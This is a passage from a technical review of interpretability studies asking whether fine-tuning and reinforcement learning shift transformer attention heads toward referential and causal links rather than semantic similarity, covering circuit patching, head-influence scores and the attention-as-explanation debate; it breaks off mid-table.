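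The value fetchers come last in the circuit, so their outputs already include any improvements made earlier. The first result therefore shows that the improvement passes through them, but not that it starts there. The second result is more informative about attention. The position transmitters affect the value fetchers' queries, so Goat's signals probably made Llama's own value fetchers attend more to the right object. However, the researchers didn't compare the attention weights directly, and a head's output depends on its values as well as its attention weights.

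The pretrained model therefore already had a mechanism for following a kind of reference, and that mechanism worked better after fine-tuning. The study didn't measure attention to similar words, so its results don't show that attention moved away from them. Last-layer averages such as Jeon and Strube's could easily miss this kind of improvement, since none of the heads in Llama-7B's circuit are in its last layer.

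The task is also a narrow test of reference. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) points out that this line of research covers only fixed states, in which objects such as the apple stay in the same box.

Vicuna, the version trained on conversations, improved by only one percentage point. A behavioral study of newer models, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026), also suggests that better answers after instruction tuning don't necessarily mean better tracking. Instruction tuning raised the scores of OLMo 2 models by up to 52.4 percentage points on a task with explicit questions about objects. It didn't help on an implicit version, where the 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The models could also track objects with made-up names, so they weren't just relying on familiar pairs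 such as keys and boxes.

### Patching only the attention weights

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) tested attention weights separately from values. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to", where the next word should be "Rebecca". The circuit that earlier research had found for this task includes "name mover" heads, which attend from the last token to the names and copy one of them to the output.

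The gap between the model's raw scores for the right and wrong names was 3.55 before fine-tuning, 11.56 after three passes through the training data and 26.83 after 100. In one name mover head in layer 9, attention to the wrong name fell sharply. The researchers then copied only the attention weights of the fine-tuned heads into the original GPT-2, one head at a time, and the circuit's heads became better at the task. Some of the improvement therefore came from changes in where the heads attend.

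However, the right answer in this task is always the name that appears only once. Adhikari trained a model with only one layer and two heads that solved a symbolic version of the task perfectly. GPT-2's heads may have become better at avoiding repeated names without becoming better at reference in general.

Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on altered sentences, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the gap was −11.06, so the model was much more likely to predict the repeated name. The attention patterns of its name mover heads had also changed. Fine-tuning seems to direct attention toward whatever helps predict the training text, whether or not that is the right referent.

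They also examined GPT-2 models with more general fine-tuning. The gap was 5.39 in an instruction-tuned version, 4.5 in one trained on mathematics, and only 3.46 in one trained on Wikipedia text. The Wikipedia model is a rough control, and its smaller gap suggests that further training doesn't always strengthen this behavior. But the models came from different developers, so their training may have differed in other ways.

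Instruction tuning can greatly change a single head's attention. In an informal experiment shared on a forum, Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version had to replace the adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog". At the position just before the new adjective, one head in layer 30 gave "quick" an attention weight of 0.37 in the base model and 0.85 in the instruction-tuned one. This head makes the model less likely to repeat "quick".

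One prompt is very weak evidence, because the figures could be quite different for another sentence, and among 1,024 heads a few will probably change a lot on any given prompt. The result also has nothing to do with reference, since the head attends more to the word that the model has to replace with a synonym. If anything, the extra attention serves a task about similar meaning.

### Longer chains of reference in newer models

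Nobody appears to have repeated the full before-and-after analysis of the box task on newer models. But Jin, Deng and Wang made a related comparison with short programs in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026). In the program "K = apple, B = K, D = B", a model asked to print D has to follow the references back to "apple". Thirteen pretrained models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama and Gemma 3, could reliably follow such chains for only 1.4 to 3.6 lines.

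The researchers froze all of Qwen3-8B's original parameters and added a LoRA with 65,537 trainable parameters. The LoRA adjusts each token's vector just before layer 14 and leaves every query and key matrix unchanged, so later heads attend differently only because their input has changed. On programs with two chains of 24 lines each, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%.

The researchers measured how much each line attended to earlier lines of its own chain and subtracted its attention to the corresponding lines of the other chain. Both chains consist of the same kind of variable names at similar distances, so a difference is hard to attribute to similar meaning or textual distance rather than reference.

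Before fine-tuning, attention consistently distinguished the two chains only at the parent line, which defines the variable being copied. With the LoRA, attention reached two lines up the chain in layers 16 to 18 and seven lines up in layer 22.

The model also relied on this attention. Blocking attention to the parent line in layers 14 to 22 lowered accuracy on chains of 6, 8 and 12 lines to between 48% and 55%, where guessing between the two chains gives 50%. Blocking the same links in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher. In another test, the model scored 65% without eight of the heads that attend further up the chain, compared with 90% without eight random heads from the same layers.

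Moving the LoRA from layer 20 to layer 21 is close to a control, because the training and the programs stayed the same. With the LoRA at layer 20, the model could follow 20.5 lines. At layer 21, it could follow only 5.2, and its attention stayed near the parent line. Training on these programs was therefore not enough by itself to produce the longer reach of attention or the improvement.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can extend attention along referential dependencies and that the model then relies on the new pattern. However, the LoRA was trained on exactly this task, and single-letter variable names have almost no meaning, so the experiment can't show attention moving away from words with similar meanings. The researchers also trained separate LoRAs on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The best single-layer LoRA raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.4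 percentage points, but they didn't trace the attention behind that gain.

Much of the ability seems to come from pretraining. As in the box task, fine-tuning made better use of something the model had already learned. The researchers trained the same kind of LoRA on copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in pretraining. With the LoRA, the model could follow 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 after 336 billion. Without the LoRA, it never reached two lines.

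### Plural pronouns depend on both reference and meaning

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied how models choose a pronoun after "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". "Them" is a natural choice, but after "Mary and her bike" the pronoun should be "her", because people don't usually wave at bikes. They used 300 sentences of each kind, described the circuit in Qwen3-1.7B, and found comparable ones in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium.

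In Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 13 links pronouns to their antecedents, so "he" attends to "John" and "her" to "Mary". A head in layer 17 attends from the last token to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", including "and". If "with" replaces "and", this head's attention to "sister" almost disappears. Two heads in layer 23 attend to "Mary" and "sister", but in the sentences about bikes they attend mainly to "Mary".

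The researchers then patched activations from the bike sentences into the sister sentences. Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the probability of "them", and the two heads had the strongest effect within it. Patching the heads' queries at the last token made no difference, but patching their keys and values at "sister" made "them" much less likely. The model's choice therefore depends on the information stored at "sister", not on a change in the last token's query.

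This complicates the contrast between semantic proximity and reference, because similarity of meaning affects which things a plural pronoun can refer to in these models. The models were more likely to use a plural pronoun for similar things, and Mary and her sister, who are both people, are more alike than Mary and her bike. If fine-tuning improved this circuit, attention to similar words and attention to antecedents might well rise together. However, the study didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning, and the researchers aren't sure that the circuit is used only for reference.

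### Attention to antecedents in translation

Translation often requires a model to find an antecedent in an earlier sentence. The English "it", for example, can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of the noun it stands for. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) studies this phenomenon along with formality, auxiliary verbs and inflection. The paper tests four instruction-tuned models, including EuroLLM and Gemma 3, on translation from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. The 50 phenomena it counts are combinations of these four types with different models and languages.

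Their basic test forced a head to give 99% of its attention from an ambiguous word to a related word, such as the antecedent. They then checked whether the model preferred the right translation more often. Because testing every head and relation would take thousands of runs, they used gradients to estimate how a tiny increase in each attention weight would affect the model's error, then mostly tested only the top 3%. This reduced the computation by more than 96%.

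Forcing some heads to attend to any of several relations improved the translations, so those heads don't seem to specialize in reference. Other heads already attended strongly to a relevant word but weren't needed. In EuroLLM 1.7B, for instance, one head in layer 24 attended strongly to the words that determine the right auxiliary verb, but reducing that attention to 1% had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suspect that other heads perform the same function. If so, fine-tuning could greatly increase one head's attention to antecedents without improving the translations.

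More attention to antecedents helped in some heads. Maka and colleagues trained the query and key matrices of single heads in EuroLLM 1.7B to attend more to the antecedent in the German text. In three trials with two heads, accuracy on German pronouns rose by 1.95 to 2.72 percentage points from 83.14%, while general translation quality hardly changed. But this method directly trained where the heads attend, which ordinary fine-tuning on translations doesn't do.

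## Studies of which heads matter after task and reasoning training

Fine-tuning can change which words a head attends to, or it can make the rest of the model depend more on a head that still attends to the same words. Suppose one head links "dog" to "Rex" and another links "dog" to "cat", and fine-tuning makes later layers respond twice as strongly to the first head's output. The model now relies more on reference, although neither head's attention map has changed.

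Most research on task and reasoning training measures how much a model depends on each head. These measurements could support the claim that training makes a model depend more on heads that follow reference or cause and less on heads that follow similar meaning, a change that comparing attention maps would miss. But they could do so only if the researchers also identified which heads are which.

### A gradient measure of each head's influence

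Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OPT-6.7B on seven tasks in mathematics, programming and reasoning about text. To measure a head's influence on a task, they multiplied its attention weights by the gradient of the model's error and averaged over $N$ examples. Written as a sum over pairs of tokens, the score is

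$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

where $L_n$ is the error on example $n$. The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as one attention weight rises. The sum therefore gives a rough estimate of what the head contributes. If a head has a score of −0.08, switching it off should raise the error by about 0.08.

This score contains attention weights but doesn't depend on where the attention goes. The head's output at token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so the gradient for each weight is $\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$, and

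$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot o_i$$

Two heads with the same output and the same effect on the error get the same score, even if one attends to an antecedent and the other to a synonym. The measure therefore can't distinguish semantic proximity from reference or cause, so the study doesn't test the claim.

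Fine-tuning changed which heads matter. Before fine-tuning, a few heads had most of the influence, and afterwards influence was spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads have equal influence and close to 1 if one head has nearly all of it, fell from 0.50 to 0.33 in Llama, from 0.48 to 0.38 in Gemma and from 0.42 to 0.38 in OPT. The patterns for different tasks also became less alike and formed two groups, one for mathematics and programming and one for reasoning about text.

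Zhao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selectively raises the influence of the heads a task needs. The fall in the Gini coefficient shows only that influence became more evenly spread across heads, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the rise was selective. It also doesn't show that influence rose, because the coefficient stays the same if every head's influence doubles. The growing differences between tasks are better evidence for selection.

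One of the seven tasks, Winogrande, consists of puzzles much like the trophy sentence. The researchers could have tested part of the claim by checking whether training on Winogrande raised the influence of heads that link pronouns to antecedents, but they compared only whole patterns of influence between tasks.

### Complex tasks as sums of simpler ones

The researchers also asked whether a task that needs two skills changes the same heads as the two skills do separately. Their example was SGSM, a set of elementary math problems that the model has to solve by writing code. They fitted the change in every head's influence after training on SGSM as a weighted sum of the changes after training on simpler tasks:

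$$\Delta_{\text{complex}} = \sum_k a_k\,\Delta_{\text{basic},k} + \varepsilon$$

The best fit, which used a set of math problems and a set of programming tasks, accounted for 97% of the variation across heads. With a different dataset, the changes from training on logical reasoning alone and on programming alone accounted for 95% of the variation in the change from training on both together.

The best-fitting tasks are the ones a person would have picked, which is reassuring. But if any further training changes the same heads in much the same way, almost any two tasks will predict a third fairly well. A control task with arbitrary labels, like Zhao and Bethard's, would show how much of the fit comes from this shared change.

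They did put the regression to practical use. The target was school mathematics in Chinese, for which they allowed only 100 training problems. The regression picked out English math problems and Chinese factual dialogues as the most relevant simpler data and set the proportions for a round of preliminary training. The table gives accuracy on the remaining 258 problems, in percent:

| Model | Before training | 100 problems only | Random mix first | Mix from regression first |
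|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.68 | 31.78 | 33.82 | 36.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29.07 | 36.43 | 34.51 | 40.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.39 | 52.33 | 51.16 | 55.03 |

The random mixes used the same two datasets in other proportions, so this is a fairly strict comparison. For Llama 3, the advantage over the random mixes is about ten problems. So the influence scores seem to contain useful information about what a task requires, even though they don't show what any head attends to.

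### Heads that join the circuit during reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, tracked the change as they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written-out solutions. The other was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem, here 16, and a program scores them. An answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 credit and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same credit.

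Every 100 training steps, they extracted a circuit for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their method uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection between components, then keeps the strongest connections. They called a head "emergent" if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's circuit, which had 56 heads.

| Training | Emergent heads |
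|---|---|
| Supervised, on 220,000 competition-style problems | 34 |
| GRPO, on the same dataset | 19 |
| GRPO, on GSM8K (elementary word problems) | 20 |

With supervised training, the new heads were mainly in the middle and late layers. About half appeared within 100 steps, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, heads kept joining and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues describe this as a search that tests heads and keeps those that help, but a correlation over time doesn't establish that training works this way.

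The contrast was less clear in Llama 3.2 1B. Supervised training again added many lasting heads, but in early to middle layers. GRPO also added many heads after step 500, so its result came to resemble that of supervised training. The researchers suggest that Llama had more basic skills to learn because it started out weaker at mathematics.

A head can also count as emergent because the prompts changed. The circuit prompts for the original model contained openings such as "We'll use Python to help us", while those for the trained models contained openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem", placed after a marker that begins the reasoning. A head that responds to this marker or to the chattier style would appear only in the new circuit, even if training hadn't changed the head. Running both models on both kinds of prompt would separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompts.

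Supervised training also used a learning rate 40 times that of the main GRPO run. This may explain part of the difference in the number of new heads, although the researchers also tried GRPO at half the supervised rate.

The finding of new heads contrasts with the box task, where fine-tuned models still relied on a circuit that existed before fine-tuning. Park and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the subject and the training method. Other evidence suggests that training reuses existing mechanisms. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites research in which the layers most important for mathematics were largely fixed after pretraining. It also cites signs that base models already represent backtracking (returning to an earlier step) and that later training mainly makes use of this representation.

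### Switching heads off and turning them up

To test whether the new heads matter, Park and colleagues multiplied their outputs by zero, by 0.5 or by 1.3. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in percent, on three sets of math problems. The GRPO heads come from step 100 of the training on GSM8K:

| Change | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Supervised heads × 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
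| Supervised heads × 1.3 | 0.00 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.33 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.33 | 30.1 | 60.2 |

Scaling up the supervised heads raised scores slightly on MATH and lowered them on the two competition sets. Park and colleagues see a trade-off between tasks, but the GRPO results don't fit a simple one. The MATH score rose whether the heads were strengthened or weakened, and the AIME score fell by the same amount in both cases. If the heads helped on one test and hurt on the other, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects. The AIME scores are also coarse because the 2024 contest had 30 problems, so a fall from 13.3% to 3.33% is equivalent to solving one problem instead of four.

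The near-zero scores in the second row are puzzling because the table lists them under the original model, and the unaltered scores are also that model's. If the researchers did switch off the heads in the original model, it already depended on them for mathematics before fine-tuning, even though they were new to the circuit.

Results from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, are also mixed. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, switching off the emergent heads lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6% and the AMC score from 66.2% to 59.0%. Switching off heads found only in the original model's circuit left the AIME score unchanged but lowered the AMC score more, to 53.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

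Setting a head's output to zero removes what the head adds for a particular text and also anything it adds to every text, which later layers may need to work normally. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a pilot test, they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros. Doing this to either the emergent heads or the original heads lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, so the test didn't distinguish the two groups.

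Scaling experiments can show that a model depends on a head, but neither they nor the circuit-finding method shows which words the head attends to. An emergent head might link "the total" to an earlier result, match two copies of the same number, or respond to the new reasoning style. *Thinking Sparks!* doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it also leaves the claim untested.

### Tokens that later text keeps attending to

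In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and measured how far back each head attends on average while the model writes its answer. They called the 30% of heads with the shortest distances "local" and the 30% with the longest "global", then averaged the attention maps in each group.

For the local heads, they measured how far each token looks back, counting any distance over 10 tokens as 10:

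$$\mathrm{WAAD}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \bar{\alpha}^{\,\text{local}}_{ij}\,\min(i-j,\,10)$$

The name stands for windowed average attention distance. With distances capped at 10 tokens, a token that gives 0.7 of its attention to the previous token, 0.2 to a token three places back and 0.1 to one 40 places back has a value of 0.7 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.3. The value is low in the middle of a stock phrase such as "by the way" and jumps where a new phrase begins.

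For the global heads, they measured how much attention a token receives from text 10 to 50 tokens later:

$$\mathrm{FAI}_j = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=j+10}^{j+50}\bar{\alpha}^{\,\text{global}}_{ij}$$

Tokens with high future attention influence, or "anchors", tended to be definitions, intermediate results and points where the solution could go in different directions. They often came at or just after the start of a phrase. About 53% of the peaks in future attention influence coincided with or followed a peak in backward attention, compared with 37% expected by chance.

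To test whether anchors affect the rest of the answer, the researchers replaced a token with other words to which the model gave a high probability at that position, then let the model continue. They measured overlap as the number of content words found in both the old and new continuations, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to anchors and 0.631 after changes to tokens with low values, and it was lower for anchors in 87% of trials.

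So the choice of anchor influences what follows. The experiment doesn't show that attention to the anchor carries this influence, because the researchers changed the token without intervening on attention. Replacing an intermediate result with another number will alter a solution more than replacing the end of a stock phrase, regardless of how the model passes the information on.

### Extra credit for the attended tokens

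Li and colleagues then changed GRPO to give some tokens more credit. In answers with nonnegative credit, they multiplied the credit by 1.5 for the top 40% of tokens on one of their measures. One version favored anchors, and another favored tokens at the start of phrases. A combined version favored anchors but passed some of the extra credit back to the start of the phrase when the preceding words largely determined the anchor.

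The table shows the average score on five sets of math problems, in percent. The models could use either about 1,000 or about 8,000 tokens:

| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Those the model was least sure of | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Anchors | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
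| Starts of phrases | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Combined | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

Giving the chosen tokens extra credit therefore improved reasoning by 1.1 to 3.8 points over ordinary GRPO. Extra credit for random tokens made almost no difference, and in the 8-billion-parameter model, extra credit for the 40% of tokens with the lowest future attention reduced the average to 33.1%. Giving every token extra credit produced an average of 39.8%, so larger training steps don't explain the gain. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the combined version scored 63.1% and ordinary GRPO 52.6%, but extra credit for random tokens also helped, raising the score to 55.0%.

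These results suggest that attention maps contain useful information about which parts of a solution matter. But both measures sort attention only by textual distance. If "48" appears in two lines of a solution, the later "48" may attend to the earlier one because they are the same token, because they refer to the same quantity, or because the calculation depends on that result. All three would raise the anchor's score equally. The study doesn't test the claim, because its measures can't separate semantic proximity from logical or referential links.

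It also analyzes attention only in the model before reinforcement learning. The researchers had most of what they needed to compare attention before and after training, since their method computes attention maps with an extra copy of the model and updates that copy throughout training. They could run the first and last versions of that copy on the same solutions, label repeated numbers and results that later steps use, and check whether training had moved attention from the repeated numbers to those results.

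### Attention to images and to an empty block

Reinforcement learning can also change where heads attend. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) measured the average attention weight from reasoning tokens to image tokens in models that process both images and text. After reinforcement learning, the weight was higher in the middle and late layers with several training recipes, and about the same in the early layers.

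Some of this could come from the length of the reasoning, because if a trained model writes less, each row of attention is divided among fewer tokens, and the image's share may rise without any change in the heads. That wouldn't easily explain why the early layers stayed the same. The measure also treats all image tokens alike, so it can't show whether the word "dog" attends more to the dog in the picture or just to the picture in general. It therefore doesn't test for a shift toward reference.

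*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) connects the two kinds of change by measuring what heads attend to and then testing which heads matter. Some models answer without written-out reasoning if the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with nothing between them. About 90% of heads gave this block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. The paper reports that a small set of these heads carries most of the signal that keeps the original model from reasoning at length. When the researchers patched single heads between the original and trained models, the heads with the largest effects were among those that attended strongly to the block.

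Here a few heads that attend to a known target account for much of the effect of training. Supporting the claim about reference requires this kind of evidence, but the target in this case is formatting, which has no antecedent and states no cause. The formatting markers are also not similar in meaning to the words of the answer.

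## Tests of whether attention weights show what a model relies on

A head can attend strongly to a word without affecting the model's answer. For example, switching off the two BERT heads that seemed to track semantic roles didn't lower accuracy on any task. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how far attention weights explain a model's output.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. Their networks read each text in both directions, and a single attention layer then assigned one weight to each word's vector. The model based its answer on the weighted sum of these vectors. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in medical records and answering questions.

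They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. For IMDb film reviews, the weights' rank correlation averaged only 0.37 with a gradient-based measure and about 0.3 with the effect of deleting each word.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to produce a different prediction. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". They kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for the most different weights that changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01. They found a set that emphasized "was" instead. Even shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many texts in all their datasets. Medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them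 determine the answer.

Serrano and Smith made a related argument in 2019 using removal tests. If attention ranks words by importance, removing the most attended items should affect predictions more than removing the others. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that removing highly attended items often had little effect, while removing items with low weights sometimes did great damage. Removal tests can also mislead. If a negative review contains both "waste" and "boring", removing either word may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model uses both.

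Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had reported but objected to their use of altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false.

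They first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On one news task, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so altering the weights there could hardly have mattered. Attention made the largest difference on the diabetes task, where F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On IMDb reviews, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between one such model's attention and the original's was 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.693. The two models' predicted probabilities differed by only 0.022 on average, and the new model's F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. This supports Jain and Wallace's main point, because a single trained model made nearly the same predictions with very different attention.

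Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They trained a simple network that looks at each word separately and combines the results using weights from another source. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | IMDb | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
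| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights worked best on three of the four tasks and nearly tied for best on the fourth, anemia. On the film reviews (IMDb and SST), the alternative weights were much worse than equal weights. The original attention therefore contained information about which words matter, even though the model's predictions didn't require that pattern.

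Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one describes how the model actually reached its answer. A picture of "it" attending to "trophy" is plausible, but the claim that a fine-tuned model relies on this link requires a faithful explanation.

How much a model's attention can vary may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks, though this doesn't prove that no alternative exists. A film-review classifier only has to produce one number for the whole text, and many combinations of words can be enough for that, whereas the answer to a question is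 often in one place.

These experiments show that an attention map isn't enough to establish what a model relies on. None of them settles whether attention weights show this in transformers, which have many heads in many layers.

### The vectors behind the weights

Each attention weight multiplies a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine how much a word contributes. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.06. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.2, more than three times as much. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed in 2020 measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

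Comparing attention weights before and after fine-tuning can mislead, because a token's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose the weight on an antecedent rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the length of its value vector falls from 2 to 0.5. The weight triples, but the contribution, measured as weight times length, falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

Length isn't enough either, because a long vector may point in a direction that has nothing to do with the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, introduced a method called LOCOS that takes direction into account. If $W_O$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head, and $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to score the answer token $y$, then token $j$ contributes

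$$\phi_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u_y$$

to the score of $y$ through this head.

In their illustration, two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki", a person the text connects with the tower. The first head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki". The second gives it a weight of only 0.08 but adds 1.3 to that score.

To find the heads that matter, Gema and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asked a question that the model couldn't answer by matching words. For each head, they added up $\phi$ over the relevant sentence and subtracted the amount expected from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. They then disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B and measured how well its answers overlapped with the right ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

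| Heads disabled | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the same comparison, using only attention weights | 0.148 |
| Top 50 by an older method that looks for copying | 0.292 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The older method favors heads that attend to the token the model is about to write. It did worst of the three, so this task does not depend most on the heads that best match identical words.

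Attention weights alone did fairly well, provided that the researchers compared the relevant sentence with the rest of the text. In two of the six models they were about as good as LOCOS. In Gemma 3 27B they were better: disabling the top 20 heads selected by attention weights lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 selected by LOCOS. The main advantage of LOCOS was its consistency across models.

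Gema and colleagues disabled the heads by replacing each head's query with a fixed average, which directly changes only where the head attends and leaves its keys and values alone. The collapse in Qwen3-8B therefore shows that the model relied on where these heads were attending, even though the researchers had found the heads by their contribution to the output.

LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the answer, so it could easily miss heads like the position transmitters in the box task, whose output determines where later heads attend. In two of the models, only two or three of its top ten heads were also in the top ten found by activation patching. The researchers therefore treat the selected heads as important as a group, without assuming that each one is essential.

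### Mixing across layers

An attention weight also applies to a position in the text, and in deep layers the vector at that position contains information from many words. In the example discussed earlier, one head's attention from "Ivory" to "a" made sense only because the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia.

Jain and Wallace's experiments suggest how much this matters. Besides recurrent networks, they tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so the vectors don't mix. These are the average rank correlations between attention and the gradient-based measure:

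| Texts | Recurrent network | Separate words |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| World news | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Attention weights agreed much better with word importance when each vector represented only one word. Jain and Wallace suspect that mixing information from several words in each vector explains the difference. The simpler network also has fewer steps between the words and the answer, which may have improved the agreement.

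Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to trace attention back to the original words. It averages each layer's maps over the heads to get a single map $A^{(l)}$. Because each layer adds the attention output to the vector that was already there, rollout gives half of the weight to the token's own earlier vector. It then multiplies the maps of all $L$ layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(2)}\tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

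For example, a two-layer model might read the words "Rex", "and" and "dog". In the first layer, "and" gives 0.6 of its attention to "Rex" and 0.4 to itself, while "Rex" and "dog" attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "dog" gives 0.1 to "Rex", 0.8 to "and" and 0.1 to itself. After the halving, the second-layer weights for "dog" are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and 0.3 of the vector at "and" comes from "Rex". Rollout then gives "Rex" a share of 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.17 in the final vector at "dog". Most of that share comes through "and", so someone who looked only at the second layer would underestimate the link to "Rex".

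This calculation makes the strong assumptions that all heads are equally important, that all value vectors are equally long, and that the attention output and the existing vector always contribute equally. It also ignores the feedforward networks. Since every number in the product is positive or zero, rollout can't represent one head canceling what another has added.

Attention sinks also distort rollout in decoders. Suppose that, in each of 12 layers, every token after the first gives the first token an average weight of 0.60, which rollout halves to 0.30. The first token can attend only to itself, so rollout never returns any of this weight to the other tokens. Together they keep $0.7^{12}$, or about 1.4%, of the total. If fine-tuning raised the average weight on the first token to 0.70, they would keep about 0.6%. Rollout would then show attention to antecedents falling by more than half,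 even if the model divided its remaining attention exactly as before.

### Raising attention to function words

A direct way to test whether attention weights matter is to change them and see what happens to the output. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya added a fixed amount to the attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) in every head and layer. They then measured how well the model used earlier context to predict words.

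With the largest addition, 2 points, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. The effects on prediction were:

| Model | Runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement |
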